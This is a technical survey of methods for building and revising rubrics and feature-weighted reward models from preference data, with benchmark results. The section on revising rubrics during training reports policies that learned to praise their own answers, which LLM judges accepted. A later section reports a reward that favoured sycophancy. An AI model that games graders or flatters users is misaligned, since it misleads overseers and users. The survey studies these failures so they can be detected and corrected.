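### Learning from pairs that are hard to separate

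Many criteria are true of both responses in a pair and therefore don't help a judge choose. *Support Vector Rubrics* borrows an idea from the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two groups depends mainly on the examples closest to it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, keep a shared bank of criteria and improve it using the pairs that the current criteria separate badly:

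1. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that tell the two responses apart. The method merges duplicates into a bank.
2. A judge applies criteria from the bank to pairs. Each criterion becomes a feature whose difference is positive if it favours the first response and negative if it favours the second.
3. The method learns how important each criterion is and which criteria suit which prompts.
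4. It finds the pairs that the weighted criteria rank wrongly or almost equally. For each one, a language model writes another response that is plausible but worse than the chosen one.
5. The model proposes new criteria from these hard cases, and the method removes criteria that have become redundant or unimportant.

For a pair of responses, the weighted total is

F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α_Mw_Mz_M,

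where z is a criterion's feature difference, w is its overall weight and α is its relevance to the prompt. A criterion contributes 1 to z if only the first response passes, and another 0.25 if the judge also thinks that response is better on the criterion. Suppose accuracy has a combined weight αw of 0.6 and conciseness has 0.3. If only response A is accurate, and both are concise but B slightly more so, then F = 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.675, which favours A.

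Sun and colleagues trained the system on about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3. After three rounds, the bank held about 1,000 criteria, of which 86 were active. For each new pair, the system uses the prompt to select six criteria before the judge sees the responses.

The main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because their superficial features often mislead judges. With the same judge throughout, accuracy was 55.2% without a rubric, 59.0% with rubrics the judge wrote itself, 82.8% with criteria from the bank and 83.1% with rubrics written by people. Four other judges using the bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

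Each part of the process helped:

| Change to the method | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| Ask what makes a good response, not what separates the pair | 73.5% |
| Propose new criteria from all pairs, not just the hard ones | 77.6% |
| Leave out the responses written as hard cases | 79.0% |
| Give the selected criteria equal weights | 64.3% |

Equal weights did the most damage, so a good list of criteria isn't enough without some idea of their importance.

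The advantage was much smaller on ordinary comparisons. Across three broader benchmarks, the judge averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with the bank. Its average fell to 78.5% when it used rubrics it had written itself, so using a poor rubric can be worse than using none.

As with failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, a pair that an annotator mislabeled by misclicking will look like a hard pair, and the method will search for a new criterion to explain it. The language model may also fail to make the responses added in step 4 worse.

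### The criteria that nobody proposed

Weights can't correct for a criterion missing from the bank. One RubricBench user supplied a personal statement in Chinese and asked for a polished version. Response A offered four suggestions for improving it, and response B supplied the revised text. The bank's criteria about clear structure and coherence favoured A. A human-written criterion requiring a revised statement instead of an analysis correctly favoured B. The bank had no criterion about whether the response had performed the task, so Sun and colleagues could not have learned a weight for it.

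The same problem was larger on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where the judge's accuracy fell from 83.3% without a rubric to 72.4% with the bank. The training pairs covered general requests, coding, science and several languages, so they may have included too few examples for proposing criteria about refusals. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would do little to fill that gap.

### Training the rubric writer on preferences

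In the methods so far, a language model proposes a rubric and the labels determine whether it is kept. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the labels to train the model that writes the rubrics. The rubrics are meant for scoring long research reports, which rarely have a single correct answer.

They collected 5,651 pairs of reports and had at least three experts compare each pair. Before the comparisons, they removed weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because comparing a report with an obviously bad one would reveal little about finer preferences.

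The rubric writer reads only the question and produces several rubrics with weighted criteria. A judge scores both reports on each criterion and calculates each report's weighted average. A rubric earns +1 if the preferred report scores higher and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric gives evidence a weight of 3 and readability a weight of 1. If the preferred report scores 0.8 on evidence and 0.5 on readability, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.9, their averages are 0.725 and 0.675, so the rubric earns +1. The training also rewards rubrics that another language model rates as coherent and relevant, and penalises formatting errors. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics that earn higher rewards.

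These are the results on held-out questions, using a 30-billion-parameter rubric writer except where the table says otherwise:

| Source of the rubric | Matches the experts' preference |
|---|---|
| People, one general rubric for all questions | 48.8% |
| Rubric writer before training | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Trained on a language model's opinion of the rubric | 61.5% |
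| Trained on the experts' preferences | 64.8% |
| Trained on both, with the formatting penalty | 65.7% |

The test set has roughly 565 pairs, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the experts' preferences. A language model's judgment that a rubric looked sensible was a weaker guide to whether the rubric picked the report people wanted.

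Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate between two experts as a practical ceiling, but the actual ceiling may be higher because the labels are majority votes, which are easier to predict than one expert's choice. For example, if every expert independently picked the more popular report 83% of the time, two experts would agree on about 72% of pairs, but the more popular report would win about 92% of three-person votes. The remaining errors may therefore come from weaknesses in the rubrics as well as disagreements between experts.

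The trained rubrics also helped train a system that writes reports. Its score on a separate benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. LLM judges produced those scores, so they don't directly show that experts would prefer the new reports.

A rubric writer trained on preferences can still learn proxies for quality. If experts prefer accurate reports and accurate reports are usually longer, a rubric that rewards thoroughness will often earn +1. But the rubric writer has to produce rubrics for thousands of questions without seeing the reports. It therefore can't tailor a different proxy to each pair, and a proxy is useful only if it works across many questions.

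### Making the criteria more reliable

As with regression weights, more pairs help only if the reason for a preference and its proxy appear in different responses. For the egg question, the developer needs a person to choose between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. If the person chooses the short answer, the criterion "gives detailed guidance" fails to predict the preference.

Testing criteria across prompts takes less work than a rewriting test because it can reuse existing labels. It can reveal coincidences, contradictions and criteria that almost never apply. It can't reveal a proxy that holds throughout the dataset, such as length when it tracks accuracy on every topic. A criterion with a high precision score should therefore still go through a rewriting test.

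A language model can write hard cases that supply the missing combinations. These work best when the instruction specifies what to change, for instance "give the wrong time but keep all the extra detail". A general request for a worse response may just produce another short one. People should also check some of the labels.

People can add criteria the model missed, such as the one about returning the revised text, but they can also write proxies. In another RubricBench example, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human-written criteria rewarded completeness and so favoured a longer email full of topics the user hadn't mentioned, while the bank's criteria correctly favoured the short one. The bank and the human-written rubrics disagreed on 26.8% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. A person could improve both by reviewing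 the criteria on those pairs.

### Fitting the prompt or working everywhere

Specific criteria are easier to apply, but there is less evidence for each one. For the question about South Africa's president, a judge given "The response names Cyril Ramaphosa" knows what to look for. But that criterion becomes wrong when the president changes, and the OpenRubrics instructions would rule it out because it contains a name. The general version, "The response provides accurate and current information", could apply to thousands of prompts, but a judge who thinks Jacob Zuma is still president will apply it wrongly.

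A rubric can lose a lot by being too general. On the research reports, the single rubric for all questions did no better than guessing, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because nobody had trained that rubric on the experts' preferences. Auto-Rubric's shared criteria did help judges on several kinds of task. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, for example, they raised one judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 87.5%. A bank that selects criteria by prompt is a compromise. Each criterion can be tested on many pairs without applying every criterion to every prompt, but the criteria must still be general enough to reuse.

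For a prompt that needs its own rubric, the developer can collect more than two responses. Four ranked responses give six comparisons, and a criterion that only rewards length is less likely to get them all right. A low pass mark weakens this check. OpenRubrics, which can use ranked lists, passes a rubric if the judge gets at least half of the group's comparisons right, then discards the individual comparisons the judge got wrong. A judge who guessed independently on all six would pass 66% of the time. Requiring at least five correct answers would reduce this to 11%.

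## Revising rubric criteria during training

A criterion that predicts people's choices across thousands of pairs can stop predicting them once training starts. The pairs are evidence only about the kinds of responses they contain, and training can lead the policy to produce other kinds.

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the egg question using two criteria: a time that produces a hard yolk (weight 5) and detailed guidance (weight 3). Soon every response recommends 11 minutes and adds several sentences of advice. Some also begin with "This is the most complete guide to boiling eggs", because the judge is more likely to accept such answers as detailed. No criterion forbids this self-praise, because none of the original responses contained it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case in which policies trained on rubrics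 began to praise their own answers, and LLM judges often accepted the praise as true.

The old criteria have also stopped telling the responses apart. Many of these methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four responses all meet both criteria, each scores 8/8 = 1, so all their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose the developer then adds "The response doesn't praise itself", with a weight of 2, and two of the responses fail it. Those two score 8/10 = 0.8 and the other two still score 1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same with a weight of 0.1, because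 dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight when nothing else varies. Adding a criterion can therefore restart learning, but a mistaken criterion can determine the whole update even if its weight is tiny.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the opposite problem early in training, when the criteria may be so strict that every response scores badly. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) looks for criteria of the right difficulty by sampling some responses from the prompt alone and others from the prompt and rubric together. If the policy meets a criterion only when given the rubric, it can probably learn that criterion but hasn't yet.

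### Turning new differences into criteria

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria while the policy trains. At each step, for each prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in eight pairs. It writes weighted criteria for any differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
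3. A language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini answers yes or no to each human-written and new criterion for each response.
5. GRPO updates the policy, using the weighted share of the criteria that each response meets as its reward.

In their pseudocode, the new criteria last for one update, and the next comparison starts again from the human-written rubric.

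Nobody labels these new pairs, so o3-mini decides which differences are improvements. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues want the method to reward useful additions such as "This reaction is specific to CO2". But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion rewarding that sentence would train the policy to make a false claim.

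They prove that the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. This supports adding criteria that people care about, but the weight of any mistaken criterion also counts toward the limit. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 4, adding a correct one with a weight of 1 lowers the total to 3, while adding a mistaken one with a weight of 2 instead raises it to 6.

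The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and, in separate runs, on 1,864 science and maths prompts. The column for GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, shows results from the science and maths runs.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
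| Fixed, written by o3-mini | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% | 36.6% |
| Fixed, written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 8%" is the 8.6-point rise on AlpacaEval, from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. On the length-corrected score, the same policy gained only 2.4 points, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four questions out of 198.

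The table also doesn't show that criteria have to change during training. The version that used single responses took them from the starting model, so it lacked both the comparisons and the policy's latest behaviour, and the absence of either could explain why it did worse. *MetaRubric* (2026), which rewrites and reweights criteria as the policy learns, tests this more directly. Freezing the initial wording and weights lowered scores by 3.17 points on a set of hard medical questions and by 4.40 points on questions about dental X-rays.

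A developer can also anticipate some of the policy's progress before training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) collects responses from other models, scores them with the current rubric, and asks a language model what distinguishes the two highest-scoring responses. It adds the answer to the rubric and repeats the process. This produces criteria for telling very good responses apart, which training will need as the policy improves, but a developer can't use it to anticipate a trick that none of the other models use.

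### Training the rubric generator and judge in turn

A rubric also depends on how a judge interprets it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train a rubric generator and a judge to work together. Their method, Rubric-ARM, starts with two copies of Qwen-3-8B that have learned to imitate existing rubrics and judgments. It then alternates between two stages:

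- Keep the generator fixed and train the judge. The judge earns a reward for choosing the response that the label marks as chosen, and for checking every criterion in the required format.
- Keep the judge fixed and train the generator. A rubric earns 1 if the judge using it chooses the labelled response and 0 if it doesn't.

When the generator and the judge train at the same time, each has to adapt to changes in the other. Suppose the generator writes "The response is thorough" for the egg question, and the judge picks the longer response, which happens to be right. The rubric earns a reward of 1. If the judge is also learning to read "thorough" as covering altitude and egg size, the same rubric may earn 0 the next time.

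Even with a fixed judge, the generator's rewards are noisy because it is trying out different rubrics. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time with rubric X and 50% of the time with rubric Y. The variance of the reward is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 with X and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with Y, for an average of 0.17. If the generator picks X or Y at random, the judge is right 70% of the time, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The extra 0.04 comes from switching between rubrics. Xu and colleagues avoid this when training the judge by writing one rubric for each pair and reusing it. (The generator can't avoid it entirely, since the difference between X and Y is what it needs to learn.)

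Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 across the ten tests of picking the better response, compared with 70.1 for the OpenRubrics models, which learned only by imitation. When Xu and colleagues trained the generator before the judge in each round, the average fell to 72.4. This is some evidence that the order matters, though a single test of following precise instructions accounts for about 70% of the drop. Their argument for alternating is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it works better than updating both models at once, because they didn't try that and their proof only compares the noise in the two stages.

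Rubric-ARM trains its rubric generator and judge only on pairs labelled in advance, using a different part of the dataset each round, and both are fixed before they are used to train a policy. The rubrics therefore improve before policy training but don't adapt to changes in the policy's behaviour. The policy's average benchmark score nevertheless kept rising over three rounds of DPO, in which Rubric-ARM labelled new responses each time, though three rounds may be too few for the criteria to become outdated. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 44.0%, compared with 42.0% using the OpenRubrics models.

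### Learning when to ignore a rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how much damage a poor rubric can do, using 300 pairs in which the rejected response has the more attractive style. They generated five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them. The table shows how often two trained judges, built from different models, picked the right response:

| Rubric | Judge built from Tulu3-8B | Judge built from Qwen3-8B |
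|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random choice | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated high | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated low | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, so some of the difference between high and low ratings follows from how it assigned them. But a random rubric didn't help much.

C2 learns to recognise bad rubrics from preference labels alone. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics and judges the responses with each one. The method calculates a margin,

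m = log(probability of picking the chosen response / probability of picking the rejected one),

and compares it with m₀, the margin without a rubric. A rubric is helpful if m is above both 0 and m₀, and misleading if m is below both. Suppose a judge gives the chosen response a 60% chance without a rubric, so m₀ is 0.41. A rubric that raises this to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still gets the pair right.

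The method keeps the most helpful rubric and the most misleading rubric for each pair. DPO trains the generator to write rubrics like the helpful ones. Reinforcement learning trains the judge to pick the right response and to classify the rubric as helpful or misleading. When the trained judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

Tulu3-8B wrote at least one helpful and one misleading rubric for 4,903 of 5,000 pairs, and Qwen3-8B did so for 4,648. So for over 90% of pairs, each model could write rubrics that led it to either answer. A reasonable-looking rubric that supports the label is therefore weak evidence about why the annotator made that choice.

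C2 averaged 58.3% across four benchmarks with Tulu3-8B, compared with 55.0% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 78.5%, compared with 74.7%. Low-rated rubrics also reduced its accuracy less. When Kawabata and Sugawara raised their share from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. C2's weaker Tulu judge sometimes rejected useful rubrics and did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good.

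"Helpful" here means only that the rubric moved the judge towards the recorded label. A rubric that rewards a proxy can therefore count as helpful, just as it can pass a label-consistency filter.

### Revising the text around fixed pairs

*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pairs, labels and DPO objective fixed and changes only a rubric added to the prompt. The rubric lists what to prefer and what to avoid for each of eight factors, including reasoning, factual grounding and conciseness. DPO still compares the same two responses, but the model calculates their probabilities with the rubric in the prompt. Every pair includes the rubric for the first 10% of training. The share of pairs with the rubric then declines to zero by the 90% point, so that the model learns to respond without it.

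The rubric text changes what the model learns from a pair. On 7,253 pairs, the updates with and without the rubric had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. The effects on performance were inconsistent. With pairs from the Tulu 3 dataset, the rubric raised Qwen3-8B's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 38.66% to 48.26% compared with ordinary DPO, but lowered Mistral-7B's score from 40.40% to 32.45%.

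After a round of training, the policy reviews feedback on its own answers, looks for repeated failures that the rubric doesn't cover, and proposes edits. A fixed program rejects edits that lack evidence, change too much or drop required wording. For Qwen3-4B trained on HelpSteer3, one edit passed. The factual grounding clause had allowed claims based on "common knowledge", and the new version required "explicitly sourced common knowledge". The edit also made the matching change to what the model should avoid, adding seven words in total.

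To separate the effect of the edit from that of more training, Chen and colleagues continued from the same model with both the old and new rubrics:

| Qwen3-4B | BBH | MATH-Hard | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 14.96% | 64.18% | 6.930 | 53.0% | 3.727 |
| Round 2, same rubric | 18.05% | 63.82% | 6.419 | 54.6% | 3.781 |
| Round 2, edited rubric | 17.80% | 63.72% | 6.825 | 54.5% | 3.836 |

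On BBH, the edited rubric did slightly worse than more training with the old one. Without the middle row, the edit would seem to have raised the score by 2.84 points. The edit helped most clearly on MT-Bench, where it prevented most of a decline. Even this evidence is weak, because the feedback used to make the edit came partly from the same test questions.

The edit may have done so little because few pairs differ in factual grounding, and better wording can't change that. By the policy's own scoring, the two responses differed in factual grounding in only 14.9% of HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 47.4% for completeness.

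### How much the starting rubric matters

If revising the rubric removed the influence of a developer's initial criteria, runs that start with very different rubrics should end with similar criteria and similar policies. The main experiments on these four methods don't test this, because none of them starts training with an empty, random or deliberately poor rubric and then revises it.

Rezaei and colleagues start every run that adds criteria with a human-written rubric, which averages 10.4 criteria per general prompt and 18.0 per science or maths prompt. When rubrics stay fixed, human-written ones beat o3-mini's by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval. They didn't try revising o3-mini's rubrics, so we don't know whether revision would close that gap. Xu and colleagues always begin by imitating the same kind of synthetic rubrics.

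The experiments on C2 come closest, but they introduce poor rubrics after training, when the judge has already learned to reject them. Training improved the rubrics that C2's generators wrote. GPT-5 rated these rubrics out of 5, and the average rose from 2.11 to 2.66 for Tulu3-8B and from 3.15 to 3.52 for Qwen3-8B. Tulu's rubrics after training still scored lower than Qwen's before it, which suggests that a weak start is hard to overcome, although the two models differ in many other ways.

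RubricOpt can't add a ninth factor. Chen and colleagues compared four sets of factors, and the sets' average scores on seven capability tests differed by at most 0.13 points. But all four sets included reasoning and completeness, and the comparison didn't involve revising the rubrics.

Some early guesses are in the instructions to the model that writes the criteria, rather than in the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues instructed o3-mini to look for attempts to game the rubric and for responses that switch languages. Its later criterion requiring a chemistry answer to stay in one language therefore partly confirmed what they already suspected.

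The responses being compared also limit which criteria can be added. If the current policy and the control model both recommend boiling the egg for 4 minutes, comparing their responses won't produce a criterion about the right time. The instructions also forbid o3-mini from adding criteria based on its own knowledge. This prevents irrelevant additions, but can let an error shared by both models go unnoticed.

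A direct test would start several runs with the same pairs and computing budget but different starting rubrics: one written by experts, one empty, one borrowed from unrelated prompts, and one that rewards only a known proxy such as length. People would then compare the final policies. If the length-based run still produced padded answers, revision wouldn't have corrected the flaw in its starting rubric.

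### When the generator and judge agree only with each other

A generator and judge that train together can develop their own meaning for a criterion. If longer responses usually win, the generator may learn to write "is thorough" and the judge may learn to treat that as "is longer". Both are rewarded, and the rubric still looks sensible to a person reading it. Training on labelled pairs limits this, because the two models get no reward for agreeing on the wrong response. That protection disappears when they judge responses that no person has compared.

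Rubric-ARM's generator receives only the prompt, so it can't tailor a rubric to one of the responses, but C2's generator receives both responses and could learn to describe whichever one it predicts will be preferred.

One check is to give the rubrics to a judge that didn't train with them. In one C2 experiment, the trained generator wrote rubrics for the ordinary judge. The judge's average across three benchmarks rose from 61.4% without rubrics to 62.7% for Tulu3-8B, and from 79.6% to 81.2% for Qwen3-8B. So at least some of what the generator learned was useful to another judge, though both started as the same base model. Xu and colleagues don't report this test for Rubric-ARM, but they do show that its choices depend little on one possible shortcut, the order of the responses.

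It is also worth swapping rubrics between unrelated prompts. If the judge's accuracy stays the same, it isn't using them.

Another safeguard is to keep parts of the grading process fixed. *EvoRubric* (2026) adds criteria during training but never changes the base rubric, the grader or the model that checks new criteria. This limits drift but preserves any mistakes in the base rubric. Rezaei and colleagues tested their policies on new prompts using only human-written criteria. Training with revised rubrics instead of fixed ones raised the average score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science and maths. However, the same model graded responses in both training and testing, so the policy could have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes.

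Agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking with people, since even perfect agreement about conciseness wouldn't show that people want shorter answers. In RubricOpt, the policy scores its own answers on the eight factors, and Chen and colleagues warn that its diagnosis of its own failures can reinforce its biases. They compared its scores with another model's judgments. When both had a clear preference, the two models agreed 91% of the time on whether a response showed an understanding of the task but only 56% of the time on conciseness, where chance is about 50%.

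*Rubricon* (2026) compares its rubrics with ones written by experts. Two rounds of refinement raised its measure of alignment between the two by 17.6%, from about 0.36 to 0.43, so the rubrics moved closer to the experts' but remained quite different. Rezaei and colleagues had people check 2 to 6 responses for each of 1,000 prompts against the human-written criteria, and used the results to choose their grader. They didn't have people check responses against the criteria that o3-mini added, where such checks are more necessary.

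The most useful check is to collect new labels as the policy changes. After each round, a developer could have people compare 200 pairs of the policy's latest responses without showing them the rubric. If the judge matched 75% of the original labels but only 60% of the new ones, the 15-point drop would be well outside the margin of error of about 7 points. The developer could then read the pairs the judge got wrong and use them to revise the criteria.

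## Reward models built on named features

In a reward model built on named features, an LLM judge scores each response on each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The developer fits the weights to chosen and rejected pairs. When an LLM judge applies a rubric, by contrast, a person usually guesses the weights or leaves them to the judge.

These reward models use the logistic regression described earlier, but their weights also determine what the policy learns. A mistaken weight therefore affects the policy's behaviour as well as the developer's understanding of the data.

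### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built an early reward model of this kind in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023). They asked a language model to rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and whether it gave enough detail. They added length as a fourteenth feature, standardised the scores and fitted one weight for each feature. GPT-3.5 gave the ratings in one version, and Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, did so in another.

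One of their examples is a question about the history of the Mona Lisa. Answer A gives the Louvre as the painting's location and Leonardo da Vinci as the painter. Answer B gives the painter as "Gian Lorenzo da Sica", working in the late 18th century. These are GPT-3.5's scores for the three features with the largest weights, measured in standard deviations from the average response:

| Feature | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Contribution to the gap |
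|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 1.050 | 0.258 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 | 0 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 1.412 | 0.264 |

On these three features alone, A is ahead by 0.522, which gives it a 63% chance of winning. Factuality contributes the most, despite having the smallest weight in the table, because the two answers differ most on it. Detail contributes nothing, even though its weight is nearly the largest. A developer who thinks factuality should count more could double its weight, which would raise A's chance to 69% without changing the prediction for any pair with equal factuality scores.

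The prediction also depends heavily on the scores. B names the wrong painter and the wrong century, yet GPT-3.5 rated its factuality above average. If B's factuality score had been −0.851, which GPT-3.5 gave to some one-word answers, the original weights would have given A a 68% chance of being preferred.

Go and colleagues compared reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model. Claude 2 then compared that response with a random one from the same 16. The ordinary reward model was a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL.

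| Reward model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Weighted features, scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The GPT-3.5 results come from a single trial, and the small difference between the last two rows on SHP could easily be chance. On HH-RLHF, though, the weighted features did much better than an ordinary reward model built from the same language model.

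Splitting quality into features explains only part of the improvement in win rate from 58.8% to 74.2%. When Flan-T5-XL rated only helpfulness, the win rate was already 70.7%, about three quarters of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from using a language model's ratings. The ordinary model was also trained on little data, at most 20,000 examples. A reward model trained on a larger collection reached 82.9% on HH-RLHF.

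Having only 14 weights does seem to make a reward harder to exploit. Go and colleagues treated one existing reward model as the true preference, trained the others on its labels, and then selected the best response from larger and larger pools. With a good reward, selecting harder should raise the true score too. On SHP, the rank correlation between the learned and true scores as the pool grew was 0.928 for the Flan-T5-XL features and 0.057 for the ordinary model. (GPT-3.5's features reached 0.981, but on pools of at most 16 responses, where there is less to exploit. The others went up to 256.)

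### From a constitution to 89 weights

Fourteen features leave out a lot of what people might want from an assistant. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with 329 in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into separately scored criteria, which then went through several rounds of revision. About 60% of the resulting 329 concerned being helpful or avoiding harm.

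Each criterion was meant to measure one behaviour in one direction, so that changing its weight has a clear meaning. A single score for political balance would not do this, because a response that argues both sides well would get the same score as one that argues neither. Separate scores for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments replaced it. Excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback also became separate criteria.

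Many criteria rarely applied in their four test settings: political questions, harmful requests, feedback on a user's writing, and job recommendations. They kept the 89 criteria that they planned to adjust or whose scores varied, in at least one setting, at least as much as a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" 10% of the time. The other 240 have no weight, so a developer training a general assistant would have to refit the reward on a wider range of prompts.

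Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to rankings made by a language model. For each prompt, they assembled a pool of varied responses and gave the model the full constitution. The model picked the response that best matched the constitution, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked the whole pool. To fit the weights, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being picked first, and the second then has a 73% chance of being picked over the third. The chance of that full ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

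They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, with about 800 rankings for each. Each model scored the criteria, ranked the responses and was later trained itself. Gemma's weights therefore describe how Gemma applies the constitution, not what people prefer, and anything Gemma tends to miss could affect both the scores and the rankings.

To train a policy, Gaebler and colleagues selected the response with the highest reward from each prompt's pool and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. Changing a few weights changed which responses they selected. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved all three models' answers to the right, including on topics left out of training. Raising the weights on four helpfulness criteria made the models both more helpful and more harmful, although the weights on harm hadn't changed. Harm increased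 because the researchers had chosen prompts for which the more helpful response was the less safe one.

### A positive weight on sycophancy

Sycophancy is hard to recognise from one response, because praise may be deserved. Gaebler and colleagues therefore measured it by comparing two responses. A language model rewrites the prompt to remove any sign of what the user wants to hear, and the model under test answers the new version. The original response scores higher on sycophancy if it is more favourable to the user's view than the new one. A separate criterion, which they call performative independence, measures movement away from the user's view.

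The fitted weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. So sycophancy raised a response's score under Gemma's reward, even though the constitution Gemma was given for making its rankings explicitly discourages it. A developer could see this by reading the list of weights, whereas with an ordinary reward model they would have had to suspect the problem and design a test for it.

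They corrected it by subtracting a penalty:

new reward = r − β × σ × (sycophancy + performative independence),

where β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward. Suppose σ is 1, one response has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 2, and another has a reward of 1.2 and a score of 0. Without a penalty, the first response becomes the training example. At β = 0.5 its reward falls to 1.0 and the second is selected instead. Penalising both criteria matters because a model trained only to avoid agreement could learn to contradict people.

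The researchers asked the trained models to rate the same text out of five for a user who liked it and for a user who disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for written arguments. Some gap remained even when avoiding sycophancy took priority over everything else. One reason is that a sycophantic response can still be selected if it mistakenly gets a low sycophancy score.

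Sign constraints are a more general safeguard. Before fitting, the developer decides which criteria are desirable and which are undesirable. The fitting procedure then cannot give a desirable criterion a negative weight or an undesirable one a positive weight, but the data still determine the size of each weight. Gaebler and colleagues left the two political criteria unconstrained, since neither direction is right in general, and got qualitatively similar results from the constrained reward.

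A constraint on sycophancy would typically turn a positive weight into zero, which removes the reward for flattery without adding a penalty. If sycophantic responses also tend to be warm, some of the blocked weight could move to a criterion for warmth. The constraint may also hide a problem, since a weight with the wrong sign can mean that the labels are biased, that the judge misapplies the criterion, or that the criterion is a proxy for something missing from the list. It therefore makes sense to fit the weights without constraints first and look into any surprising signs.

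### Injecting gender bias into the labels

A list of criteria can also block a bias that nobody has noticed, if none of the criteria can express it. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with job recommendations. The model read a description of a person and chose between two jobs, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

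They then corrupted the labels by reversing, with probability q, each label whose preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype. The share of labels that fitted the stereotype rose from 52–58% at q = 0 to 100% at q = 1. They trained five neural reward models and the rubric-based reward on the corrupted labels, and used each to select training responses.

Policies trained with neural reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often as bias in the labels increased. They also became more likely to recommend films according to gender, although the training hadn't covered film recommendations. Policies trained with rubric-based rewards changed little, with or without sign constraints.

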